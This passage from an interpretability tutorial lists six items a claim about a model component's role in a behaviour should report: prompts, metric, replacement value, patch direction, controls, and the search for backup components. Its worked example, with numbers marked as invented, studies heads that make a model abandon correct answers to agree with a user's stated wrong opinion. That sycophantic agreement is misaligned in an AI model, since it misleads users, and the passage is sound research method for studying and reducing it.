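and $B$ gets 0 too. Someone who deleted $A$ as irrelevant would switch the behaviour on. The values are still correct as shares, because the intact network does not show the behaviour and there is nothing to divide. Before acting on a low value, a researcher should therefore remove the part from the intact network as well.

### What a safety claim should state

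A claim that a component matters to a behaviour needs at least six pieces of information:

1. **The prompts**, including how the researcher chose and varied them. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on several paraphrases of each prompt. If $s$ is the effect on one wording, their consistency score is $1 - \text{Var}(s)/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, averaged over prompts. Effects of 0.6, 0 and 0 on three wordings score only 0.33, while three equal effects score 1.
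2. **The metric**, with its scale and the intact model's score. A necessity of 0.06 can mean very different things depending on what counts as 1.
3. **The replacement value**, such as zero, an average, or the activation from a named matched prompt. For steering, this is the direction and the strength.
4. **The direction of the patch**, along with the behaviour it refers to, since the same patch can be noising for one behaviour and denoising for another.
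5. **The controls**: random components of the same kind and number, ideally from the same layers, and tasks that the intervention should leave alone.
6. **The search for backups**, including which components the researcher removed first, which others they then tested, and what they found.

Such a claim might read as follows, with invented numbers: "We used 500 science questions, in three wordings each, that the model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion. When the prompt included the opinion, we replaced the outputs of ten heads with their outputs on the same question without the opinion. This lowered agreement with the user from 100% to 25% and accuracy on unrelated questions by one point. Replacing ten random heads from the same layers lowered agreement only to 97%. We then tested every other head in turn, with the original ten still replaced, and found two whose effects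 had grown. Replacing those two as well lowered agreement to 10%."
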